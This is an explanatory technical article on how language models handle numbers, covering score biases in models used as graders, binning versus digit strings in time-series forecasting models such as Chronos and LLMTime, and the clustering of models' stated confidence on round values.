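### Favorite scores in models that grade text

Developers often use one language model to grade text written by another, usually on a short scale such as 1 to 5. Each score from 1 to 5 is a single token under both single-digit and three-digit tokenization, so a model's preference for a particular score can't come from how the tokenizer splits it. Tokenization could matter on a scale that goes up to 10, because single-digit tokenization splits 10 into 1|0. Software that reads only the first token would then read a 10 as a 1.

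Models used as graders favor particular scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favored 4.

They changed one feature of the prompt at a time and counted how many scores changed. The table shows the range across five graders for BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses.

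| Change to the prompt | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Letters (E to A) instead of numbers | 18–31% |
| Roman numerals (i to v) instead of ordinary digits | 17–33% |
| Descriptions listed from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 | 24–46% |
| An example answer worth 5 points added | 35–46% |

Grading with letters or Roman numerals instead of digits changed many individual scores, but each grader's overall distribution of scores stayed much the same, except with Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. If DeepSeek-V3 had favored the digit 5 itself, it should have given far fewer top scores when the top score was A or v. A grader's favorite scores seem to depend mainly on how generous it is, and only partly on a preference for certain digits.

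Adding the example answer worth 5 points changed the most scores for every grader on this benchmark except Qwen3-8B, but it also brought the scores closest to those of human graders, so a changed score isn't necessarily a worse one. Examples worth 1 to 4 points tended to pull the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models toward the example's own score. Li and colleagues leave open what causes these shifts.

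### Reversing the scale

A more direct test is to keep the digits and swap their meanings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven models grade responses on a normal scale, where 5 means excellent, and again on a reversed one, where 1 means excellent. They converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale as 6 − s. A grader that follows the descriptions should give an excellent response 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, which converts back to 5.

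Graders don't always repeat their own scores, however, even at a temperature of 0. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale twice and compared how often the two normal runs agreed with how often the normal and reversed runs agreed. The difference is the amount of disagreement that the reversal adds. The table gives the results for six of the graders on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries.

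| Grader | Same score when repeated | Same score after reversal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 have about the same agreement after the scale is reversed, but Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when the scale stays the same, so reversal affects it much more. Across all five benchmarks, reversal added disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, by more than 2 points in 30 of them. Qwen3.5 122B was more sensitive to reversal than the smaller 27B version on four of the five benchmarks.

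Some of the score changes that Li and colleagues reported after switching to letters or Roman numerals would probably have happened without the switch. When Kim and colleagues reran identical prompts, between 2% and 36% of scores changed, depending on the grader and the benchmark.

Tokenization can't explain the effect of reversing a five-point scale, because the grader chooses from the same five tokens each time. A number preference could explain it, since a grader that tends to write 4 will rate a response too high on the normal scale and too low on the reversed one. But a grader that has learned to associate high numbers with quality could also make mistakes when 1 means excellent, even if it doesn't favor any digit. Kim and colleagues don't separate these causes, and they caution that the difference in agreement should not be read as a breakdown of causes.

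The effect also depended on which criterion the models were grading. For six of the seven graders, reversal mattered most when they graded a summary's coherence or relevance and least when they graded its consistency with the source article. Kim and colleagues suggest that a grader is steadier when it can check a response against something outside the response. They offer this only as a hypothesis because some other criteria did not fit the pattern.

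### Correcting for number preferences

If a grader's number preferences are stable, researchers should be able to measure them separately and remove them. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) tried to do this in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* by asking graders for random numbers.

Their method works on the probabilities that a grader assigns to each possible score. Instead of taking the most probable score, they calculate a probability-weighted score:

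score = Σ p(y) × y

Here p(y) is the probability of the score y. If a grader gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the result is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. This weighted average makes finer distinctions than the five whole numbers allow, but it also lets a slight preference for one number shift every score.

To measure the preference, Asato and colleagues ask the same model for a random number on the same scale, using ten different wordings, and average the probabilities. If the model had no preference, every number would have the same probability, which is 0.2 on a five-point scale. They then adjust the grader's probabilities:

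corrected p(y) ∝ p(y) × (uniform probability / probability in random requests)^λ

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the correction amounts to subtracting the preference. The parameter λ sets its strength and is chosen using examples that people have already scored.

Suppose a model gives 4 a probability of 0.5 in random requests and 3 a probability of 0.2. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the probability of 4 by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and leaves 3 unchanged. If the grader gave 3 and 4 equal probability for a response, the corrected probabilities are 0.71 for 3 and 0.29 for 4, and the score falls from 3.5 to 3.29.

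Asato and colleagues tested five open-weight graders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version they asked for a random number, and in another they put the grading instructions before that request. They compared their method with contextual calibration, an older method that measures preferences by giving the grader a meaningless input such as "N/A". The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over the five graders. A value of 1 would mean that the grader ranked the texts in the same order as people did.

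| Task | No correction | Random request | Random request with instructions | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of responses | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

The correction usually helped. The largest gain was on sentence similarity, but most of it came from one model. Adding the instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's correlation from 0.075 to 0.470, while the other four graders gained only about 0.02 on average.

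The correction did little to improve helpfulness grading. On this task's scale of 0 to 4, human graders gave 4 most often, while all the models except Prometheus, which its developers trained specifically for grading, gave most responses a 3. Because the models did not favor 3 when asked for a random number, the correction treated it as underused and made it even more probable. The method's weakness is that the preference it measures with random requests did not cause the overuse of 3 in grading. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor result to the models' limited ability.

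That preference may not be very stable either. In these tests, Llama 3.1 8B favored the highest number on the scale, but when Coronado-Blázquez asked the same model in Spanish for a number from 1 to 5, it usually chose 3. Asato and colleagues also found that preferences changed with the range of the scale and when they added grading instructions. The strength of the correction, λ, is also hard to set. When they raised its upper limit from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 14B's correlation on summaries fell from 0.490 to 0.300 in the version with instructions, because the best value on the tuning examples didn't carry over to new ones.

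Kim and colleagues' remedy is to grade each response on both the normal and the reversed scale, convert the reversed score back to the normal scale and average the two. This doesn't require measuring the preference. If a grader favors 4, that preference raises its score on one scale and lowers it on the other, so at least part of the effect cancels out. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, averaging improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single run on the normal scale. Most gains were small. For example, Gemma 4 31B's rank correlation on SummEval rose from 0.394 to 0.408.

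On three other benchmarks, which use the grader's scores to pick the better of two responses, averaging raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases and lowered it in two. Some of that gain may come from breaking ties, since two averaged scores are less likely to be equal than two whole numbers. The method doubles the computation needed for grading, but it needs no human scores for tuning and works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

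## Binning and digit strings in numerical forecasting

Forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand or stock returns usually start from a time series, a list of values recorded at regular intervals. A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so forecasting a time series with one requires converting the values into tokens. Developers have mostly done this either by giving each value a single token that stands for a bin, or range of values, or by writing the value out digit by digit. Both methods limit precision, and some newer forecasting models use neither.

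### The error from binning

Suppose a system replaces every value in a bin of width w with the bin's midpoint. If the values are spread evenly across the bin, the error e is equally likely to be anywhere between −w/2 and w/2. The mean squared error is then

(1/w) ∫ e² de = w²/12

with the integral running from −w/2 to w/2. The square root of this, about 0.29w, is a typical size for the error. For the bin "2.5 to 3 million", it is about 144,000. Halving the width of the bins cuts the mean squared error to a quarter.

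This is called quantization error, and even a forecaster that always picked the right bin would have this error. If the values aren't spread evenly, the error can be larger or smaller than the formula gives. For example, values that lie near one edge of a bin are all off by almost w/2 in the same direction.

### How Chronos bins a series

Chronos was an early attempt to train a language model on time series instead of text. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, took existing architectures, mainly one called T5, and changed little except the vocabulary. The system works in four steps:

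1. It calculates s, the mean absolute value of the series so far, and divides every value by s.
2. It assigns each scaled value to the nearest of B evenly spaced points between −15 and 15. Each point is the center of a bin and has its own token.
3. The model predicts the next token, having learned to do so with the usual cross-entropy loss.
4. The system converts the predicted token back to the center of its bin and multiplies by s. Repeating the forecast many times gives a range of possible futures.

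Two of the vocabulary's 4,096 tokens mark padding and the end of a series, which leaves B = 4,094 bins. In the original units, the bins cover about −15s to 15s and their centers are 30s/(B − 1) apart.

This spacing is a problem for a series that varies little compared with its overall level. For example, if a series alternates between 999,000 and 1,001,000, its mean absolute value is 1,000,000, so the spacing is 30,000,000/4,093, or about 7,330. The bin that contains 1,000,000 runs from about 996,800 to 1,004,200. Every value in the series therefore gets the same token, and no amount of training would let the model forecast the movement.

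Standardizing the series first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, solves this. The standard deviation here is 1,000, so the same 4,094 bins would be only 7.3 apart in the original units. Ansari and colleagues suggest this workaround for series with a high level and little variation.

A series with rare spikes has the opposite problem. If every 20th value is 1 and the rest are 0, then s is 0.05 and the highest bin is centered on 0.75, so Chronos records each spike as 0.75. If only every 50th value is 1, it records each spike as 0.3.

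Such series don't seem to have dominated the benchmarks. On 27 datasets that Chronos had not seen in training, its largest version ranked second in the accuracy of single-value forecasts and beat standard statistical methods fitted to each series.

### Writing values digit by digit

Three digits can distinguish 1,000 bins using only ten different tokens. If a value is scaled to between 0 and 1, a first digit of 7 places it between 0.7 and 0.8, and a second digit of 3 narrows this to between 0.73 and 0.74. Each further digit makes the interval ten times narrower and the mean squared quantization error 100 times smaller.

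*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used digit strings to forecast with GPT-3 and Llama 2, without training either model on time series. Its method, LLMTime, scales the series so that a chosen percentile of its values equals 1. It then fixes the number of decimal places, drops the decimal point and separates the values with commas. With two decimal places, 0.123 becomes "1 2" and 12.3 becomes "1 2 3 0". The model continues the text, typically 20 times, and the forecast is the median of the continuations.

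Digit strings can be less precise than bins. If LLMTime scaled the alternating series so that 1,000,000 became 1, two decimal places would give steps of 10,000, which is coarser than Chronos's bins. Four decimal places would give steps of 100, but the longer numbers would leave less room for the history of the series. LLMTime can also subtract an offset from the values first, which helps for the same reason that standardizing does.

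The best number format depended on the tokenizer. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422|35|630. Putting spaces between the digits makes each one a separate token, which improved GPT-3's forecasts. Llama 2's tokenizer already splits numbers into single digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

GPT-4 forecast less accurately than GPT-3. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's tokenizer, which they couldn't easily make produce an unbroken stream of single digits, and partly to the further training that made GPT-4 a chat model. Llama 2's chat versions also generally forecast worse than its base versions, even though both split numbers the same way, which suggests that chat training matters by itself.

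*TOKON* (2025) avoids uneven splits, such as 102|3|.|37 for 1023.37, by rescaling the series to integers that each have their own token. This typically makes the text two to three times shorter, but rounding to integers is a form of binning and loses some precision.

### The best number of bins

Narrower bins reduce quantization error, but each bin then contains fewer training examples. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, prove a theorem that describes this tradeoff. In their setup, a model sees N random samples from a smooth probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1, and learns how often samples fall into each of 2^k equal bins. A bin can be a single token or a string of k binary digits. The risk, meaning the expected squared gap between the estimated density and the true one, added up over the interval, is

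risk ≈ (2^(−2k)/12) ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k/N

The integral term is the bias, which arises because the estimated density is flat within each bin while the true density usually slopes. At a distance e from the middle of a bin, the two differ by about f′ × e, and the average of e² is again the squared bin width divided by 12. Since the width is 2^(−k), this gives the factor 2^(−2k)/12.

The term 2^k/N is the variance from having a limited number of samples. A bin of width w and probability p receives about Np samples, with a variance of about Np. Dividing the count by Nw turns it into a density with a variance of p/(Nw²). Multiplying this variance by the bin's width and summing over all bins gives 1/(Nw), which equals 2^k/N because w = 2^-k.

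To find the best number of bins, write M for 2^k and a for the integral of f′(y)² divided by 12. The risk is then a/M² + M/N. Its derivative, −2a/M³ + 1/N, is zero when

M = (2aN)^(1/3)

With eight times as much data, the best number of bins doubles, which takes one more binary digit.

Song and Bahri tested the theorem on a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1. The integral for this distribution is about 9.45, so a is 0.79. With N = 16,384, the formula gives an optimal number of bins of about 30, or 4.9 binary digits. In the experiment, the risk was lowest at about five digits. The table shows the theorem's predictions.

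| Binary digits | Bins | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | 0.0027 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.0002 | 0.0039 | 0.0041 |
| 12 | 4,096 | under 0.0001 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The theorem is about learning one fixed distribution from 16,384 samples. Chronos learned from about 84 billion observations and predicts a different distribution for each history, so the theorem doesn't mean that Chronos should have used 30 bins.

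The theorem also assumes that the model can reproduce any set of bin frequencies exactly. When Song and Bahri used only 1,024 samples and more than nine binary digits, a model with one output per bin had about the risk the formula predicts, but a model that wrote digits had a much lower risk. They suggest that the digit model tends to learn smooth distributions and so is less likely to fit the noise in nearly empty bins.

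Both digit formats that Song and Bahri tried also did better than one-token bins on real data, assigning higher probability to the correct values on all 11 datasets compared. On a wine dataset, for example, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.21 and 0.24 for the digit formats and 1.67 for the bins.

### Why some digits matter more than others

Cross-entropy ignores the numerical distance between single digits, just as it does between longer tokens. Suppose the correct value is 200, and two models each give the first digit, 2, a probability of 0.5. When they get that digit wrong, one model writes 199 and the other writes 900. Training supplies the correct 2 before a model predicts the next digit, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would write after a wrong first digit. The two models can have the same loss even though one is off by 1 and the other by 700.

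The loss also weights every digit equally, although an error in an early digit changes the value most. Errors can be even larger in formats with exponents. Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, write 72.5 as the six tokens +, −, 1, 7, 2 and 5, meaning +725 × 10⁻¹. If the model writes + instead of − as the second token, the value becomes 7,250. However, this format covers a very wide range without scaling, and it gave better predictions than an output layer trained on squared error.

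Even rare errors can distort the average of many sampled forecasts. Song and Bahri found that drawing more samples could make the average worse, because it raised the chance of including an extreme value. They reduced the error by training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit.

Another approach changes the loss. The number token loss, as given in *DEL* (2026), adds the expected distance between the predicted digit and the correct one, multiplied by a chosen weight. In the example of 200, the correct first digit is 2. If the model puts half the probability on 2 and half on 1, the added term before weighting is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the second half is on 9 instead, the term is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

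*Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduces a loss called DIST², which rewards the model for giving some probability to nearby digits. If the correct digit is 5, a bell curve with a variance of 1 gives a target of about 40% for 5, 24% each for 4 and 6, and 0.4% for 2. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) applies a distance-aware loss to every token that can be read as a number, including multi-digit tokens.

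### Rewarding the whole number

Losses that measure distance one digit at a time still ignore place value. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* where the correct value is 100. Both 101 and 200 differ from it by one in a single digit, but 200 is 100 times as far away.

Chen and colleagues' method, GenRe², scores a number only after the model has finished writing it. The score is the negative of the squared error, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring numbers more likely. They tested the method on 100 tabular prediction tasks, using eight binary digits, which can distinguish 256 values. The table shows the root mean squared error and R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. For the models that write digits, the prediction is the median of 128 samples.

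| Output and training | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous value, squared error | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| One-token bins | 0.544 | 0.617 |
| Digits, cross-entropy | 0.548 | 0.612 |
| Digits, plus number token loss | 0.548 | 0.613 |
| Digits, plus DIST² | 0.546 | 0.610 |
| Digits, plus reward for the whole number | 0.519 | 0.646 |

The reward reduced the error by about 5%, while the distance-aware losses reduced it by at most 0.5%. However, the result depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures in the table come from ReMax. Another algorithm, GRPO, reached an error of 0.532 with binary digits, and with decimal digits it made the starting model worse.

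Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict how long programs take to run on a graphics chip, using decimal digits and an exponent. Further training with cross-entropy raised the error from 1.1 to 16.4, and adding DIST² raised it to 560, probably because of a few enormous predictions. Training with the reward kept the error at 1.1. Even then, R² was about zero, so the squared error was about as large as if the model had always guessed the average. The predictions ranked the programs better than before, with the rank correlation rising from 0.54 to 0.60.

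The reward has a drawback for forecasts that need to express uncertainty. In one task, training cut the entropy of the model's output (how spread out its predictions are) by more than half. When Chen and colleagues took the best of many samples instead of the median, the original model eventually did better than the trained one because its samples covered a wider range. They warn that this kind of training can make a model's uncertainty estimates unreliable.

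### Comparing bin counts and spacing

Ansari and colleagues found that adding bins to Chronos modestly improved its single-value forecasts. Its score for whole distributions improved at first, then got worse as more bins were added. But they tested only evenly spaced bins, with data scaled by the mean absolute value.

In *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2025) varied the number of bins, the scaling and the spacing. They started from Qwen 3, a language model with 600 million parameters, and trained it on time series. The table shows the mean absolute scaled error, the average size of the model's error divided by the average size of the error from a simple forecast that repeats the previous value.

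| Scaling and spacing | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by mean absolute value, even spacing (Chronos) | 4.87 | 3.15 | 2.47 |
| Divide by mean absolute value, narrower bins near zero | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Standardize, even spacing | 2.34 | 2.39 | 2.59 |

Chronos's scheme needed the largest vocabulary to do well, while standardized series did best with the smallest. Models trained from scratch showed a similar pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on starting from a language model. Small differences, such as 2.34 against 2.39, mean little because the table gives a single result for each combination, but the high errors of Chronos's scheme with 512 and 1,024 tokens are much clearer.

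Training loss was a misleading guide to forecasting accuracy. With 512 tokens, Chronos's scheme had both the lowest training loss (1.3) and the highest forecasting error of the nine combinations. When most values fall into a few wide bins, the next token is easy to predict but gives little information about the value.

Bins can also have different widths so that each contains about the same number of examples. *Discrete Tokenization Unlocks Transformers for Calibrated Tabular Forecasting* (Elmatad, 2026) used more than 270 such bins to predict runners' pace from their earlier races. The model learned from bell-shaped targets that gave some credit to bins near the correct one. Its average error was 35.9 seconds, compared with 40.3 seconds for a tuned version of XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method for tabular data.

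Elmatad then ran shorter tests to see which targets gave the best-calibrated distributions. If predicted distributions are calibrated, 10% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest departure from this pattern. It was 0.0045 with bell-curve targets that were broader for wider bins, and 0.0107 with ordinary cross-entropy.

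Those figures come from checkpoints that Elmatad chose for the best calibration. Among the checkpoints chosen for accuracy, the gap was much smaller (0.0264 against 0.0293). The choice of target barely changed the average error in either case. The results come from a single dataset, and the bins don't cover paces faster or slower than those in the vocabulary.

### Extreme values in financial series

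Stock returns are hard to bin because most daily changes are small and a few are very large. If a stock's daily return has a mean absolute value of 1%, Chronos's bins are about 0.007 percentage points apart, which is close enough together for ordinary days. But the range ends at about ±15%, so the system would record a one-day fall of 25% as a fall of 15%. After a calm period with a mean absolute return of 0.5%, the limit would be 7.5%.

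Chronos has predicted stock returns poorly without further training. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested it on daily US returns with histories of different lengths in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*. With five days of history, R² was −46.9%, meaning its squared errors were much larger than those of a simple benchmark forecast. With 512 days, R² was −1.4%. CatBoost, the best conventional method they highlight, had an R² between −0.25% and −0.03%.

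A short history gives a poor estimate of s, which could make the bins fit badly, but it also gives the model less information to learn from in general. When Rahimikia and colleagues trained a smaller Chronos model from scratch on financial data, it avoided the very large errors with short histories and came much closer to CatBoost in simulated trading before costs. Chronos's general approach can therefore work much better on returns than the original model did, and the training data seem to have been a large part of the problem. These results don't show how much the limited range worsens the forecasts.

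*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared Chronos with ten other models on five large US stocks. Chronos made the best forecasts in one of the two Amazon tests, where it was significantly better than always predicting a return of zero. Only one other model was significantly better than the zero forecast, on Google's stock. When returns are this hard to predict, the models' average errors are nearly equal, so comparing averages reveals little about how well bins handle rare extremes.

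### Models that keep the original values

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Series as Language* that the successors to Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, no longer use discrete, binned values or next-token prediction. Some recent papers, including Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin's, still describe Chronos-2 as if it did.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that scales the series, cuts it into short stretches called patches, and uses a small neural network to turn each patch into an embedding. The model does not convert the values to tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so 999,000 and 1,001,000 remain different inputs.

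Chronos-2 also predicts quantiles instead of tokens. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. For a quantile q, the usual training loss is

q × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast

(1 − q) × (forecast − outcome) if it is lower

A forecast of the 0.99 quantile that is 10 too low has a loss of 9.9, while one that is 10 too high has a loss of 0.1. The loss grows with the size of the miss, so the model doesn't have to learn from examples which values are close together. Many earlier models predicted only the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, according to *Chronos-2* (2025), an earlier report on the model. Chronos-2 adds others, including 0.01 and 0.99, to cover rare events better.

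On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2 reduced error relative to a simple seasonal forecast by 5.2 percentage points more than the next-best model did. This result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the bins, because Chronos-2 can also use related series, such as weather data when forecasting energy demand, and that ability alone accounted for 4.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues went back to discrete tokens, but replaced Chronos's evenly spaced bins with tokens learned by a neural network. A token can represent the shape of a stretch of the series instead of a single value. The system stores the scale of the series separately and exactly, using the hexadecimal digits of the number as held in computer memory, so 3.14159 becomes the eight tokens 4, 0, 4, 9, 0, F, D and 0. The model forecasts about as well as Chronos-Bolt, and it can also classify series and generate new ones.

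## Why stated confidence clusters on round numbers

The original Chronos used bins by design. A chatbot that rates its confidence from 0 to 100 can write any whole number in that range, yet it usually writes one of a few round ones. Such clustering in reported numbers is called heaping. A confidence score that a model writes out in its answer is called verbalized confidence, an idea that Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2022.

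### How few values models use

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured heaping in six models. The models answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The table gives averages over the three datasets.

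| Model | Different values used | Share of top three values | Most common value | Right when stating it | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 85.3% | 95 (42.1% of answers) | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 78.2% | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 88.6% | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 81.5% | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 92.1% | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 78% |
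| Qwen3-30B | 15 | 90.3% | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 68% |

The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available confidence values, and 89–97% of their confidence ratings were multiples of five. The most common value was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100%, it was right 79% of the time, just one point above its overall accuracy.

### Rounding and defaults

Rounding and falling back on a default can both produce round numbers, but a default loses more information. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five, such as from an internal estimate of 83% to 85%, never moves a number by more than 2.5 points. A model with a default writes 95% for almost any answer that looks acceptable, so the number carries little information about that answer and can be off by any amount.

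Rounding can't turn 79% into 100%, so it doesn't explain Gemini's most common answer. But overconfidence alone doesn't prove that a model uses a default, because its internal estimate may also be too high. Better evidence comes from models whose activations contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Probes of their activations did better on the same questions, scoring 0.6–0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

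The default may be specific to numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, and in 80% when it used a numerical scale on which 5 meant "certain".

Models depart from their usual values when an answer is obviously wrong. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, inserted answers into the responses of five open-weight models and let the models write only the probability. When the inserted answer belonged to a different question, the average stated probability was 0.18. The models had much more trouble telling plausible answers apart. A correct answer received exactly the same probability as another model's wrong answer in 46% of pairs, and correct answers averaged only 0.056 higher. Spelling made a larger difference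 on one dataset, where the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more than an accepted alternative.

To tell how much a model rounds its confidence, researchers would need a separate measure of that confidence before the model writes the number. One candidate is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, though this also depends on the prompt. When Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, the average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

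Switching from the bare question to the original prompt also reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The calibration errors of the two measures differed by an average of 0.304 after the bare question, and the switch shifted that difference by 0.287 on average. Stated confidence is itself sensitive to the wording of the prompt, though *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found it more stable in larger models.

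Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's activations just after its answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not explain. A model can therefore compute something about its confidence before it writes the number, even if the number represents it poorly.

### Measuring how well confidence separates right from wrong

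Calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so Dai and Wang used meta-d′, a measure from psychology. They rescaled confidence to run from 0 to 1 and counted scores above a threshold, such as 0.9, as high. If H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

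The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. A model that is highly confident in 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones would have a meta-d′ of 1.28. If the two shares were equal, meta-d′ would be 0.

Dai and Wang also divide meta-d′ by d′, which is meant to measure task performance. A ratio of 1 should mean that confidence captures all the available information. But their formula for d′ also compares confidence in right and wrong answers, so it is unclear what the ratio adds.

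Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Out of every 100 answers, Gemini gave about 68 a confidence of 100, and 54 of those were right and 14 wrong. Of the other 32, 24 were right and 8 wrong. Even if Gemini had given every right answer among those 32 more confidence than every wrong one, a randomly chosen right answer would have had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one less than 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper reports 79%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the results on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones deserve less trust than the clustering on round numbers, which other studies also found.

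### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang repeated the test with shorter scales and added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B. The table shows meta-d′ and the ratio averaged over all seven models, and calibration error averaged over the original six.

| Scale | meta-d′ | Ratio | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
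| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Every model did best with the 0–20 scale, but the gain over 0–100 was modest (GPT-5.2's meta-d′, for example, rose from 1.84 to 1.92). Each step on the 0–20 scale equals five points on the 0–100 scale, so the gain can't come from more precision. The models must have chosen among those steps differently.

The 0.9 threshold may account for part of the difference. On the 0–100 scale, scores from 91 to 100 exceed it. On the 0–20 scale only 19 and 20 do, and on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales only the top score does. The same habit of avoiding the top score would therefore affect meta-d′ differently depending on the scale.

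Raising the bottom of the scale showed that models adapt poorly to new endpoints. On a scale from 60 ("no confidence at all") to 100, a model that is 80% sure should write 92. All six models were worse at separating right from wrong answers on this scale, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's scores spanned little more than one point.

Confidence scales with unusual ranges reduced clustering on round numbers but didn't remove it. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five are 15 of the 74 options, but they made up 71–83% of the ratings. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58–68%, and 9–21% of the ratings fell clearly outside the range. Meta-d′, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, fell on both scales.

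At most 6% of the answers fell clearly outside the 0–73 scale, so the models can't simply have kept writing 90, 95 or 100. They seem to default to a round number near the top of whatever scale they are given.

Unfamiliar scales can also make estimates less accurate. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems in which the correct probability could be calculated from the facts provided. When those facts were percentages, scales of 0–13 and 0–15 each raised the average error by about 6.8 percentage points compared with 0–100, even though the models repeated a number from the problem in under 2% of cases instead of 31%. These results don't contradict Dai and Wang's, because Jhang didn't test 0–20, which is easier to convert to percentages, and calculating a probability differs from rating one's own answer.

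### Calibration error when most bins are empty

Clustering on round numbers also makes expected calibration error unreliable. With the usual ten bins, scores of 90, 95 and 100 all go into the top bin, where overconfidence at one score can cancel out underconfidence at another.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for half its answers and 100% for the other half. The 90% answers are all correct, and 90% of the 100% answers are correct. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the calibration error is zero. With 20 bins, the same answers fall into two separate bins, each with a gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, so the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

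The choice of bins can change the measured calibration error enough to change conclusions. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang found an error of 0.082 with 10 bins and 0.102 with 20. The error was 0.051 with 10 bins that each held about the same number of answers.

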